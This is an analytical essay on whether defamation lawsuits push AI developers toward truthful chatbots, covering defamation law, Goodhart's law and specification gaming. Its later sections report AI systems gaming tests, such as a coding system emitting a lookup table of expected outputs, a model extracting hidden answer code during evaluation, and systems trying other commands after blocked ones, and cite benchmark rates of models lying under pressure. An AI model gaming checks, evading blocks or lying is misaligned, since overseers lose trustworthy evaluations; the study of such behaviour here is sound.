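# Lawsuit Risk as an Imperfect Proxy for AI Truthfulness

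## The claim and the law behind it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, sometimes make up false statements and present them as fact, which researchers call hallucination. In October 2025, the conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Google for defamation in Delaware, alleging that a Google chatbot had told users he shot a man in the leg and pleaded guilty to reckless endangerment. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Meghan Adams (2026) listed this among 22 statements before letting the suit go ahead, and Google has not argued that any of them is true. If the same chatbot made up a date for the Peace of Westphalia, giving 1658 instead of 1648, a student might well copy the error into an essay, but nobody could sue over it.

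Some lawyers and commentators hope that suits like Starbuck's will push AI developers to build truthful models. The objection is that such suits give a developer a reason to lower its lawsuit risk, which is different from making its model truthful. Lawsuit risk means the harm a developer expects from legal claims over its model's statements, including legal fees, payouts and bad publicity. A developer can lower this risk by getting rid of the invented shooting, but not by correcting the treaty date.

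### Why language models produce false statements

A model first learns to predict a very large body of text, in a stage called pretraining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that pretraining leads to errors even if the text contains none. The proof compares writing a valid sentence with the easier task of judging whether a given sentence is valid. Any model that writes can also serve as a judge, by accepting a sentence if it gives that sentence a probability above some threshold and rejecting it otherwise. The model's rate of false output is at least about twice this judge's error rate on an even mix of true sentences and random errors, minus correction terms that are small in cases like the ones below.

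Where true and false sentences look alike, the model will write false ones. Models seldom misspell because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow none. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts.

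Developers then train the model further, partly to remove such errors, but tuning it to most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, trains it to guess. These tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, while an admission of ignorance earns zero. As late as November 2026, *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) still described right-or-wrong scoring as the prevailing practice. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds two explanations from the research literature: human raters, whose preferences steer much of the later training, favour answers that agree with them, and there is a mathematical proof that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input.

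The same applies to claims other than dates. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, report that an early version of ChatGPT falsely described Lemley, a law professor, as having been found liable for misappropriating trade secrets. They guess that this happened because Lemley has written academic articles about trade secrets, so his name and the offence appear close together in the training text. A false accusation and a wrong birthday can thus both arise when a model has too little information and fills the gap with something plausible. This matters to the dispute because a developer could in principle reduce both kinds of error at once.

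### Truthfulness, honesty and accuracy

People use these three words loosely, but a model can do well on one while doing badly on another. From here on, truthfulness means how far a model's statements on all subjects are true and how far it avoids asserting what is false. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) distinguish truthfulness, which is checked against the world, from honesty, which is checked against what the system believes. A model that says the 1658 treaty existed because it "believes" so is being honest, even though the statement is false.

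Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness to honesty as the standard, partly because it avoids the question of what it means for a machine to believe something. They also see a loophole in an honesty standard. If false statements are advantageous and the standard requires only honesty, training may produce a system that believes whatever it is useful to assert.

Honesty can still be measured, at least roughly. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) asked models neutral questions about a fact to find out what they took to be true, then asked again in situations that rewarded a false answer, such as drafting a press statement. They counted an answer under pressure as a lie if it contradicted the neutral one. Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in about 27%. Those models are old now, but the broader pattern is still informative. Across the 27 models that Ren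 and colleagues compared by size, those trained with more computing power tended to give correct neutral answers more often (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60).

Accuracy on a test is narrower still. It is the share of questions a model answers correctly, and it can rise while truthfulness falls. Suppose a model has the right answers to 60 of a test's 100 questions. If it abstains on the other 40, it scores 60 and asserts nothing false. If it guesses on all 40 and gets ten right, it scores 70 but asserts 30 falsehoods.

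Defamation law fits none of the three neatly. A court asks whether a particular statement is false and then considers the state of mind of the people behind it, not what the model "believed".

### What a plaintiff must prove

Defamation is a false statement of fact, communicated to a third party, that harms the reputation of an identifiable person or organisation. The states word the test differently, but Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026), a law firm's memorandum for clients, gives the usual four elements for a US claim:

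- publication to a third party
- of a false statement of fact about the plaintiff
- with the required degree of fault
- that harmed the plaintiff's reputation.

A single answer to one user may count as publication, but people who look themselves up and find a falsehood have no claim on that basis alone, because no third party has seen it. Whether an output counts as a statement of fact depends on the request. In an example from Henderson and colleagues, a user asks what crimes a man named Brian Lee has committed and the chatbot makes up a robbery, which is probably a factual assertion. If the user had instead asked for a story about a robber called Brian Lee, the answer would be fiction and the developer should not be liable.

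The treaty date does not meet the requirement that the statement be "about the plaintiff". Neither does a wrong drug dose or a false account of how a tax rule works, however much damage follows. People harmed by bad information can bring other kinds of claim, but these have often failed against publishers. Henderson and colleagues cite a case in which a court held that the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia was not liable for wrongly showing a deadly mushroom as edible. They call the case law mixed, and some courts have found liability for negligent misstatements of verifiable fact.

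Fault is the hardest element for people suing over AI to prove, and the standard depends on who is suing. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a public figure has had to prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Despite the name, the test does not concern ill will. The plaintiff must prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence and, when the defendant is a company, must show that the people responsible for the publication had that state of mind. Private persons generally need to prove only negligence, a failure to take reasonable care, although in disputes of public concern they too may need to prove actual malice to recover damages without proof of loss.

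Courts built these rules for newspapers, where one person wrote the sentence and another approved it. A chatbot composes its answer on the spot, and no employee sees it first. Every developer knows that its model will defame someone sooner or later. The legal question is whether that general knowledge is enough, or whether someone at the company must have known about the specific falsehood about the specific person. Henderson and colleagues note that courts applying the actual malice standard have generally required specific knowledge, which would rule out liability for most hallucinations about public figures.

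Notice, meaning a complaint telling the developer that a particular output is false, changes this. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Eugene Volokh, a law professor who has written extensively on AI and libel, thinks a company that learns of a specific libel from its program and does nothing is acting with reckless disregard for the truth. Quinn Emanuel point out that courts usually measure fault at the moment of publication, so a complaint cannot make an earlier answer culpable. But a chatbot publishes the falsehood again each time it repeats it to a new user, including after the complaint. Starbuck relies on this, because his letters reached Google's legal department before any of the 22 statements in his suit. Adams accepted that the letters might help to prove actual malice, though at that early stage Delaware law requires only that a claim be possible.

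In a brief for an earlier suit against OpenAI, a legal clinic at New York University saw the appeal of a middle course, a rule based on notice. NYU Engelberg Center's *ChatGPT Might Tell the World You're a Criminal. Can You Sue?* explains that if the law ignored what a company learns afterwards, people would have no remedy even against an accusation the company knew its chatbot kept repeating. If knowing that models hallucinate were enough alone to make a company negligent, nobody could release one. A notice rule avoids both results. It also ties the developer's legal exposure to the statements people complain about, which are mostly statements about themselves.

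### Immunity, and the law elsewhere

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services in the United States from liability for content that someone else provided, so a person defamed in a forum post usually cannot sue the forum. The difficulty for AI developers is that their systems may generate content that no one else provided. Henderson and colleagues expect protection for a system that only quotes existing pages word for word, and much less for one that generates claims found in none of its sources. Volokh and the legal scholar Jane Bambauer go further, arguing in *Can AI Libel You?* (2026) that the statute offers AI-generated content no protection at all. The James Madison Institute's *AI Free Speech and Fitting LLMs into Existing Law* takes the contrary view that a model remixes and predicts other people's speech and so would generally count as a protected service.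 Quinn Emanuel treat the question as unsettled. Google did not include Section 230 among its three grounds for dismissing Starbuck's suit. Even where the statute applies, it may now save a company less money than it used to, because a federal appeals court held in August 2026, as Techdirt reported, that Section 230 is a defence against liability and not an immunity from being sued.

German law is harder on the developer because a court can order a company to stop spreading a false claim without first finding it at fault. According to Techdirt, a Munich court did this in 2026 over Google's AI search summaries, which it classed as Google's own content. EU data-protection law requires personal data to be accurate whether or not an error hurts anyone's reputation, so it can cover a person's wrong birthday but not a wrong treaty date.

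### The hope, and the four premises against it

The case for liability is based on deterrence. If a developer has to pay for the harm its model's falsehoods do, it will spend money on preventing them. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, calls on US courts to impose this liability. Henderson and colleagues oppose both broad immunity and broad liability, and want the law to reward investment in techniques that make models more trustworthy. Volokh, writing in Reason, doubts that a blanket immunity would be wise, because people will more readily act on a first answer without checking it as chatbots become more reliable, so the remaining errors may do more damage. Volokh also warns that once some claims succeed, weaker ones will follow, and a company must pay to defend against each of them even if it wins.

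Other people who want truthful AI have less faith in this route. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor of technology and regulation, complained in the University of Oxford's *Large Language Models pose a risk to society and need tighter regulation* (2024) that "current governance incentives focus on reducing the liability of developers and operators" and on profit, rather than on making the technology more truthful. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) worry less about spectacular fabrications than about small, confidently stated inaccuracies and oversimplifications, which add up over time and have no obvious victim. They propose a direct legal duty on developers to reduce them. Evans and colleagues (2021) had reached a similar view when they rejected a standard that would penalise only damaging falsehoods, because damage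 is expensive to trace and because the standard would overlook people who are harmed indirectly or never find out that they were deceived.

The objection to relying on lawsuits is a case of what economists call Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once people work to improve the measure. Set out in full, it has four premises:

1. Developers act to lower their lawsuit risk.
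2. Lawsuit risk reflects a small and unrepresentative share of a model's false statements.
3. A developer can lower lawsuit risk cheaply without making the model more truthful.
4. Effort therefore goes to the errors that someone could sue over, and other falsehoods stay as they were or increase.

Premise 1 is easy to accept in a weak form, since companies want to avoid being sued. But the objection works only if lawsuit risk makes a real difference to what developers do, and developers also have customers, who dislike wrong answers on every subject.

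In premise 2, "unrepresentative" matters more than "small". A tax authority that audits only a few returns still gives everyone some reason to file correctly if it picks them at random. Lawsuits could work the same way if any false statement might lead to one.

The objection depends mostly on premise 3. A false accusation and a wrong date can come from the same weakness in a model, so the only dependable way to stop the accusations might be to make the model better at recognising what it does not know. A developer who cared only about lawsuits could then still end up with a more truthful product. The objection holds only if there are cheaper ways to avoid lawsuits.

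Premise 4 combines a modest conclusion, that other falsehoods stay as they were, with a stronger one, that they increase. The first holds if nobody works on those falsehoods. For them to increase, the effort to avoid lawsuits would have to make something else worse, for instance by taking researchers away from general accuracy or by changing the model in ways that add errors on other subjects.

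## Goodhart's law and specification gaming

Goodhart's law began as a remark in a 1975 paper on monetary policy in the United Kingdom. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. Suppose a central bank notices that inflation tends to follow the amount of money in a certain kind of bank account. If it restricts those accounts, people can move their money into other kinds, and the amount in the restricted accounts stops predicting inflation.

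Most people know the law in a broader wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) attributes this version to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits Keith Hoskin with the rewording and Strathern with making it popular.

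For chatbots, the regularity would be that developers whose models make fewer false statements face fewer lawsuits. This may well hold while developers give little thought to lawsuits. Whether it still holds once developers try to avoid lawsuits depends on how false statements and lawsuits are connected.

### Four ways a measure can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a regulator who cannot observe a goal directly and so acts on a metric. Here the regulator is anyone who hopes to get truthful models through lawsuits, the goal is truthfulness, and the metric is low lawsuit risk. The paper distinguishes four ways in which acting on the metric can break its connection with the goal.

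In the *regressional* variant, the metric equals the goal plus random noise, so anyone who selects for a high metric also selects for noise. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the example of picking a basketball team by height. Tall people are better at basketball on average, but the tallest candidates will usually be worse players than their height suggests. Similarly, a hospital might choose among twenty chatbots by picking the one whose developer has the fewest defamation claims. That chatbot is probably a little more truthful than one picked at random, but its developer has probably also been lucky, or has few users.

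*Extremal* failures occur when a relationship that holds in the ordinary range breaks down at extreme values. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges, which may read too low in winds stronger than they can withstand. Among ordinary chatbots, those that attract fewer legal claims may also state fewer falsehoods. But a chatbot that attracts no claims at all might refuse to discuss any living person and still invent treaty dates and drug doses.

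The *causal* variant covers correlations that break down when someone changes one of the variables directly. People carry umbrellas when it rains, but carrying one will not make it rain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from AI training. Informative answers tend to be long, so a program that learns to score answers may come to reward length, and training against its scores then produces longer answers that are no better. Manheim and Garrabrant call the bluntest form "metric manipulation", in which someone sets the metric directly and changes nothing else, like a teacher who alters the grades. A name filter, software outside the model that stops a response when a listed name appears, lowers lawsuit risk in much the same way. The model still generates the false accusation, but the filter keeps users from seeing it.

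*Adversarial* failures involve a second party with its own goals. The best-known kind is the cobra effect, named after a possibly untrue story about colonial India. The British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. In Manheim and Garrabrant's account, the regulator uses an incentive to give someone else a stake in the metric. That person then changes another cause of the metric, one that the regulator had overlooked or assumed would stay constant.

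This last description fits lawsuits best. A developer wants to make money, and liability makes lawsuits an expense. It therefore has reason to work on anything that affects this expense, including the truthfulness of its model, how quickly its staff answer complaints, and the quality of its lawyers. The name filter also fits this description, as metric manipulation by the developer instead of the regulator. The regressional variant applies too, as it does to any imperfect measure, but it does little damage. The extremal variant would matter only if developers tried to bring their lawsuit risk close to zero.

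Demski and Garrabrant add that the four variants tend to appear in order as optimisation becomes more powerful: regressional, causal, extremal, then adversarial. They have in mind AI systems that start out weak, but a company with a legal department can behave adversarially from the start. There may therefore be no early period in which lawsuit risk tracks truthfulness well, apart from noise.

### How much harm the mismatch does

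El-Mhamdi and Hoang ask when it is merely useless to keep improving a measure and when it is harmful. They write the measure as a sum:

proxy = target + discrepancy

For lawsuits, the proxy is how safe a developer is from legal claims, and the target is how truthful its model is. The discrepancy is everything besides truthfulness that affects the developer's legal safety. El-Mhamdi and Hoang represent optimisation as selection. They keep only the options with the highest proxy values, then check whether a higher proxy still goes with a higher target among those options.

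They call the Goodhart effect weak if that correlation falls to about zero, so that more pressure on the proxy does nothing for the target, and strong if it turns negative, so that more pressure does damage. The outcome depends on how common very large discrepancies are. With a normal distribution (the bell curve), huge discrepancies are so rare that the correlation fades extremely slowly and the proxy stays useful for a long time. With an exponential distribution, which has a fatter tail, and a target that has an upper limit, the target improves for a while and then levels off. With a power law, where enormous discrepancies are far more common, the correlation can become negative.

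If developers differ only modestly in legal skill and luck, the one with the fewest lawsuits probably owes much of its record to a good model. But if some cheap measure prevents nearly all lawsuits without changing the model, the developers that adopt it will have the best records, regardless of how good their models are.

Selecting strongly on a proxy can backfire even when the proxy initially correlates highly with its target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit on how selective one can safely be when the discrepancy between proxy and target has a fat tail. At a correlation of 0.9, it may be counterproductive to pick from anything narrower than about the top half of the options. At 0.99, the limit is the top 14%. Choosing safely from the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

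These results assume that the discrepancy is independent of the target. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop this assumption and find that it matters. When the target and discrepancy both follow bell curves and the target varies more, the correlation still falls to zero, but the target keeps rising as the proxy rises. They call this case benign, and it shows that a measure can still be worth pursuing after it loses its correlation with the target among the top options. They also construct a case in which the discrepancy has a fat tail and its largest values occur where the target is lowest. In that case, the target falls to its minimum as the proxy rises and, surprisingly, falls faster when the tail is thinner.

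Independence is a doubtful assumption for lawsuits. A developer whose model makes many false accusations will receive more complaints, so it has more to gain from filters and good lawyers. If such developers do invest more in them, the largest discrepancies will occur where truthfulness is low, as in the case that produced the strong effect. This is a guess about how companies behave, which a theorem can't confirm.

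A weak effect roughly matches the modest conclusion in premise 4. A strong effect would require other falsehoods to increase by more than the false accusations decrease.

### Measures that leave something out

Lawsuit risk is a noisy measure of truthfulness, and it also leaves out whole subjects, such as diplomatic history. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies such incomplete measures with a model in which a person cares about several attributes of the world but gives a machine a reward that depends on only some of them.

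Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Users have limited attention, which the model represents by capping the sum of the squares of these four values at 100. The best result is 5 for each, a total of 20. But the designers reward only revenue and engagement, because those are easier to measure than well-being. If no value can fall below zero, the system ends up with about 7.1 for each of those two and zero for the others, a total of about 14.

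As long as an unrewarded attribute is above its minimum, the machine can reduce it, use the freed resources on a rewarded attribute, and increase its reward. So if the machine settles into a stable state, every unrewarded attribute will be at its minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, any fixed reward that omits an attribute will eventually leave the person worse off than at the start, by an arbitrarily large amount.

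Those conditions are demanding:

- The reward never changes, and the machine pursues it to the limit.
- All the attributes draw on a shared, limited resource, so that past some point improving one means worsening another.
- Gains in any one attribute become less valuable, or more expensive, as it grows.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to outweigh everything gained elsewhere.

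A developer avoiding lawsuits only partly meets these conditions. Its researchers' time and computing power are limited, but improving accuracy about people need not take resources away from improving accuracy about history, since one change might reduce both kinds of error. The developer also wouldn't make its history answers worse on purpose, since it would gain nothing and would annoy its customers. But avoiding lawsuits still gives it no reason to devote resources to subjects that don't affect its lawsuit risk.

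Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that if the machine must leave the omitted attributes unchanged, every gain in the reward is a real gain for the person. Similarly, if lawsuits lead a developer to remove false accusations and nothing else gets worse, its model has become more truthful, though perhaps only slightly.

Their other remedy is to keep changing the reward. At each step the person rewards the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they require, lets the machine improve them a little, then chooses again. This leads to steady improvement as long as the machine does not waste resources or change the world faster than the person can respond. Courts can also change what they penalise, but they are slow: by the time a judge let Starbuck's suit go ahead, developers had released several new models.

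### A worked example

The size of the loss depends on how many other falsehoods the developer could have removed with the same effort. Suppose a model makes 1,000 litigable false statements (ones someone could sue over) and 100,000 others. The developer has ten units of effort, and each unit can remove either 100 litigable falsehoods or 5,000 of the others. These numbers are invented, but a litigable falsehood may well take more work to remove, since it concerns a particular person and may need separate attention.

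| Use of the ten units | Litigable falsehoods left | Other falsehoods left | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None spent | 1,000 | 100,000 | 101,000 |
| All on litigable falsehoods | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Five units on each | 500 | 75,000 | 75,500 |
| All on other falsehoods | 1,000 | 50,000 | 51,000 |

A developer that wants to minimise lawsuit risk spends everything on reducing the falsehoods that could get it sued and leaves 100,000 false statements, compared with 51,000 for a developer that wants to minimise falsehoods.

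Whether the lawsuits have done harm depends on what the developer would have done without them. If it would have spent nothing, they have removed 1,000 falsehoods, all of them damaging to somebody, without reducing accuracy elsewhere. But if it would have put all ten units into general accuracy, perhaps to please customers, the lawsuits have nearly doubled the number of false statements its model makes.

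The table also counts every falsehood equally, though some do more harm than others. A unit of effort removes fifty times as many non-litigable falsehoods as litigable ones. If the average litigable falsehood does more than fifty times the harm of the average non-litigable one, the developer that thinks only of lawsuits prevents the most harm. A made-up shooting could easily be fifty times worse than a wrong treaty date, but it is much less clear that it is fifty times worse than a wrong drug dose.

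So far, each unit of effort removes only one type of falsehood. This leaves out the best hope for lawsuits, which is that fixes made to avoid them also reduce other falsehoods. A per-complaint fix stops the outputs people complained about and leaves the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged. A general fix reduces false statements across many people or subjects, including ones nobody complained about. Suppose a general fix removes 60 litigable falsehoods and 3,000 others per unit. A developer worried only about lawsuits will still choose per-complaint fixes, because they remove 100 litigable falsehoods per unit. If per-complaint fixes removed only 50, the same developer would choose the general fix and end up with 400 litigable falsehoods and 70,000 others. The developer's motives are the same in both cases, but the second leaves 29,600 fewer falsehoods in total. The difference depends on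 which fix removes more litigable falsehoods per unit, which is the question premise 3 raises.

### Specification gaming

AI researchers met the same problem when they began giving machines scores to maximise. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". When the objective is a reward used in training, people often call the behaviour reward hacking.

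In a well-known case, OpenAI trained a program to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners using the game's own score, which came from hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could drive in circles and repeatedly hit three targets as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored 20% more on average than human players. Krakovna and colleagues attribute behaviour like this to a badly specified task, not to a flaw in the learning method, which did find a way to a high score.

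*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured specification gaming in AI systems that write software. For each of 30 large programming tasks, the system received a written specification and a set of visible tests, which checked one feature at a time. A set of hidden tests combined the same features and required nothing beyond the specification. A program that met the specification would pass both sets, so the study measured gaming as the difference between the two pass rates.

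In one task the system had to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. It wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It also produced a 2,900-line table listing the correct output for each visible test. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, because it only worked for programs it already contained. The search procedure kept whichever version scored best on the visible tests, so it selected the table.

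Such deliberate tricks were rare. More often, the system wrote separate code for separate features, and these failed when they had to work together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues do not regard this as deliberate. The system had fixed whatever each visible test checked, but none of those tests checked the whole program. A developer that promptly handled every defamation complaint, one at a time, might similarly neglect accuracy without ever deciding to.

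The measure is weak because a program can fail the hidden tests when the task is hard. Stronger models had smaller gaps, which is consistent with lack of skill causing at least part of the gap. But lack of skill cannot explain why the search selected the table over a working compiler.

Gaming can also make a measurement useless. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, tried to estimate the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated so often, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer, that the result depended on how METR counted the cheating. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR did not consider either figure reliable.

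Researchers disagree about whether the problem shrinks as models improve. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), a November study, found signs of gaming on 18 of 20 programming tasks across eight models, but concluded from Claude Opus 4.8 that recent Claude models had overcome the problems users reported earlier. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, cites a test of the same model by the software company Cursor, in which an AI auditor judged that 63% of the model's successful solutions came from looking up a known answer. Rogero calls the evidence mixed on whether more capable models game more often, but finds that they game in more sophisticated ways. The survey also reports that models often look for another route when the first is blocked. After Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain commands that gave access to answers, its systems tried other commands.

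### Courts and companies, training and models

Lawsuits can affect what a chatbot says only indirectly, in two steps. Courts make some of the model's statements expensive for the company, and the company then changes the model, mostly through training, which adjusts it towards outputs that score well. Either step can go wrong. The company may cut its legal costs without making the model more accurate. Even if it wants fewer false accusations, it has to express that goal as a score. If it trains the model on a thousand questions about real people, the model may answer those questions correctly and still invent crimes for people the questions didn't cover.

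Economists have long studied the relation between courts and companies as a principal-agent problem, in which one party designs incentives for another whose actions it cannot fully observe. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) notes that setting rewards for AI is a closely related problem. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell draw a parallel with contracts, which never cover every possible situation. In each case, someone writes down only part of what they want, and someone or something else acts on it.

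A company can game a rule more easily than a model in training can, because it can read the rule before acting, negotiate, and lobby for an immunity. The boat program found its lagoon by trial and error, whereas a legal department can work out the cheapest response to a ruling on the day it is published. But a company that expects a court to see through a trick may decide not to try it, and a plaintiff can demand a broader change to the model as part of a settlement.

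Courts are also more flexible than a reward formula. The game awarded points for each target no matter how the boat reached it, but a judge can look at what a company did and decide that it was reckless, because the legal test is open-ended. Judges can also revise the rules in later cases, much as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend changing the reward. This flexibility is the best reason to think that the law will suffer less from gaming than training does.

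Revision has limits, though. Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined several features. On the database task, the gap between visible and hidden results fell from 35 points to 9, but on the compiler task it grew by 25 points because the system struggled to satisfy more conflicting demands. Courts also hear only the cases that plaintiffs bring, so revising defamation law would not address false claims about events like the Peace of Westphalia, where no one has standing to sue.

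The database program shows that a system can do well on a measure and badly on its purpose without any trickery, so intention matters less than the word "gaming" suggests. Much the same could happen in a company where lawyers pass complaints to engineers, engineers close them, and managers count the closed complaints, even though everyone is doing their job. A critic of such a company would only need to show that the easiest way to close a complaint leaves the rest of the model unchanged, not that anyone acted in bad faith.

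### An earlier version of the argument

In 2021 Evans and colleagues proposed standards that would apply to AI statements on any subject, whether or not they hurt someone. No system can avoid every error, so they suggested penalising "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that AI systems of the time should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. The standard would become stricter as systems improved. Certification bodies would test whether a system was reliably truthful, and adjudication bodies would rule on challenged statements. Evans and colleagues worried that political interests might capture these bodies and use them for censorship or propaganda.

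One critic objected that such a body can measure only whether statements seem true to its assessors, which the critic called credibility, and not whether they are truthful. The law might say "truthful", but it would enforce good assessment results, and a developer could get those most efficiently by trying to satisfy the assessors. When the assessors' judgment differs from the truth, the developer has a reason to follow the assessors. The critic described this as a textbook Goodhart problem.

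The critic also feared that a standard would shift harm into forms it didn't cover instead of eliminating it. If a standard rules out 95% of the ways a system could mislead people, but training still rewards misleading them, the system may use the remaining 5% far more often. Similarly, a champion chess program forbidden to checkmate with its queen would still beat almost anyone by using its other pieces. People may also trust the system more because it has met an official standard, which would make the remaining deceptions more effective.

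How far this applies to today's chatbots depends on why they make false statements. A model that invents a treaty date because it has too little information is not pursuing a strategy, and stopping it from inventing accusations will not make it invent more dates. The point about trust is more worrying, because if lawsuits made chatbots noticeably more careful about people, users might assume that they had become equally careful about medicine. Volokh raises a similar concern, described in the first section, about users who stop checking answers.

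The point about measurement applies even more to lawsuits than to certification, its original target, because defamation suits leave most subjects untested. A certification body could test statements on every subject, so its errors would come from its assessors' ignorance or bias.

### The objection that the law never aimed at truthfulness

A lawyer might reply that this argument misunderstands defamation law, which exists to protect people's reputations. The court in Starbuck's case may have to decide whether Google wrongly damaged his reputation, but it won't try to estimate how truthful the chatbot is overall. If Google stops the chatbot from repeating those claims about Starbuck, the law has worked. Evans and colleagues list defamation alongside perjury and fraud among the laws that govern human truthfulness, but a law can encourage people to tell the truth without being a measure of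 how truthful they are. On this view, defamation law cannot fail as a proxy for truthful AI because nobody designed it to be one.

The premise is right, but the conclusion does not follow, because something becomes a proxy through how people use it. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect by the goal someone has and the measure they use for it, not by the measure's original purpose. A smoke alarm that cannot detect carbon monoxide is not defective, but a family that relies on it to do so is in danger. Similarly, defamation law becomes a proxy for truthfulness when people rely on it to produce truthful models.

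Krakovna and colleagues also observe that the circling boat is a success for a researcher who only wants to know whether a learning method can maximise a score, but a failure for someone who wants the boat to finish the race. Similarly, a filter on Starbuck's name would give Starbuck a remedy but disappoint anyone hoping for a more truthful chatbot.

Given this objection, critics cannot fairly say that courts are failing at their job, or that a developer cheats when it fixes only what a plaintiff complained about, since that may be all the plaintiff wanted. They can still criticize people who expect these suits to do more than resolve the plaintiff's complaint. The law's purpose does not settle whether those people are wrong, because laws often have effects that nobody intended.

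## Which false statements create a risk of being sued

Premise 2 holds that lawsuit risk reflects a small and unrepresentative share of a model's false statements. One way to test it is to estimate what different falsehoods cost the developer. For a single false statement, lawsuit risk is roughly the product of three numbers:

lawsuit risk = chance of discovery × chance of a claim after discovery × cost of the claim

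Discovery means that someone who could sue learns of the statement. The cost includes any payment, the developer's own legal fees and bad publicity. The figures below are invented to show how the formula works.

| False statement | Chance of discovery | Chance of a claim | Cost of the claim | Lawsuit risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A celebrity committed a crime | 0.5 | 0.2 | $1 million | $100,000 |
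| An unknown private person committed a crime | 0.01 | 0.05 | $300,000 | $150 |
| A treaty dates from the wrong year | any | 0 | none | $0 |

The wrong date carries no risk because, however many historians notice it, none of them can sue. The accusation against the celebrity carries about 670 times the risk of the one against the unknown person, mostly because it is more likely to be discovered. Fans, journalists and staff look celebrities up every day, and eventually one of them passes the falsehood on. An unknown person might be the subject of one question a year.

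A developer bears the combined risk from all its model's statements, though. If a model makes 1,000 false accusations against unknown people for every one against a celebrity, the unknown people account for $150,000 of a total risk of $250,000. The developer can't know which of the thousand will sue, so it has some reason to make the model more careful about people in general.

A complaint increases the risk. Suppose the unknown person finds the accusation and writes to the developer, and the chatbot later repeats it. The person is now watching for it and can show that the developer knew about the accusation. If the three numbers rise to 0.5, 0.3 and $600,000, the risk rises from $150 to $90,000, so a developer that wants to avoid lawsuits will deal with complaints first.

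### What defamation law leaves out

A wrong treaty date carries no risk of a lawsuit because it isn't about anyone, but many false statements about people carry no risk either. In the United States, nobody can sue for defamation of a dead person. If a chatbot invents a bribery conviction for a politician who died last month, the family has no claim unless the statement also damages their own reputations. This rule alone protects most historical biography from defamation suits.

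Members of a large group can rarely sue over a false statement about the group, because it doesn't identify any one of them. American courts seldom allow such claims when the group has more than about 25 members. For example, the three partners of a dental practice can each sue if a chatbot falsely accuses them of fraud, but no dentist can sue if it falsely accuses most dentists in Ohio, even though that statement insults thousands of people.

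A false scientific claim is more likely to create a risk of being sued if it is about a particular company's product. The company can sue over the claim, though it usually has to prove that it lost sales. A chatbot that says a particular brand of sunscreen causes cancer therefore creates some risk for its developer. The same claim about sunscreen in general creates almost none, even though it might lead more people to stop using sunscreen.

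Flattering falsehoods don't harm a reputation. A chatbot with too little information about a surgeon might make up a malpractice judgment or a prestigious award. The surgeon could sue over the judgment but not the award, and has little reason to complain about the award. Yet a patient who chose the surgeon because of the made-up award might be worse off than one put off by the made-up judgment.

The last gap is that people may not find out what a chatbot has said about them. The subject of a newspaper article can read the same page as everyone else, but a chatbot's answer may reach only one user, and the next user may get a different one. An employer might ask about a job applicant, read about a theft that never happened, and hire someone else. The applicant could have a strong claim but never learn about the false answer. Even an applicant who asked the chatbot and got the same answer would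 have to find somebody else who saw it.

### Fame and the burden of proof

People often worry that developers will make their models tell the truth about celebrities and neglect everyone else. False statements about famous people are more likely to be noticed and bring worse publicity, but in the United States famous people also have a harder time winning defamation cases, because public figures have to prove actual malice.

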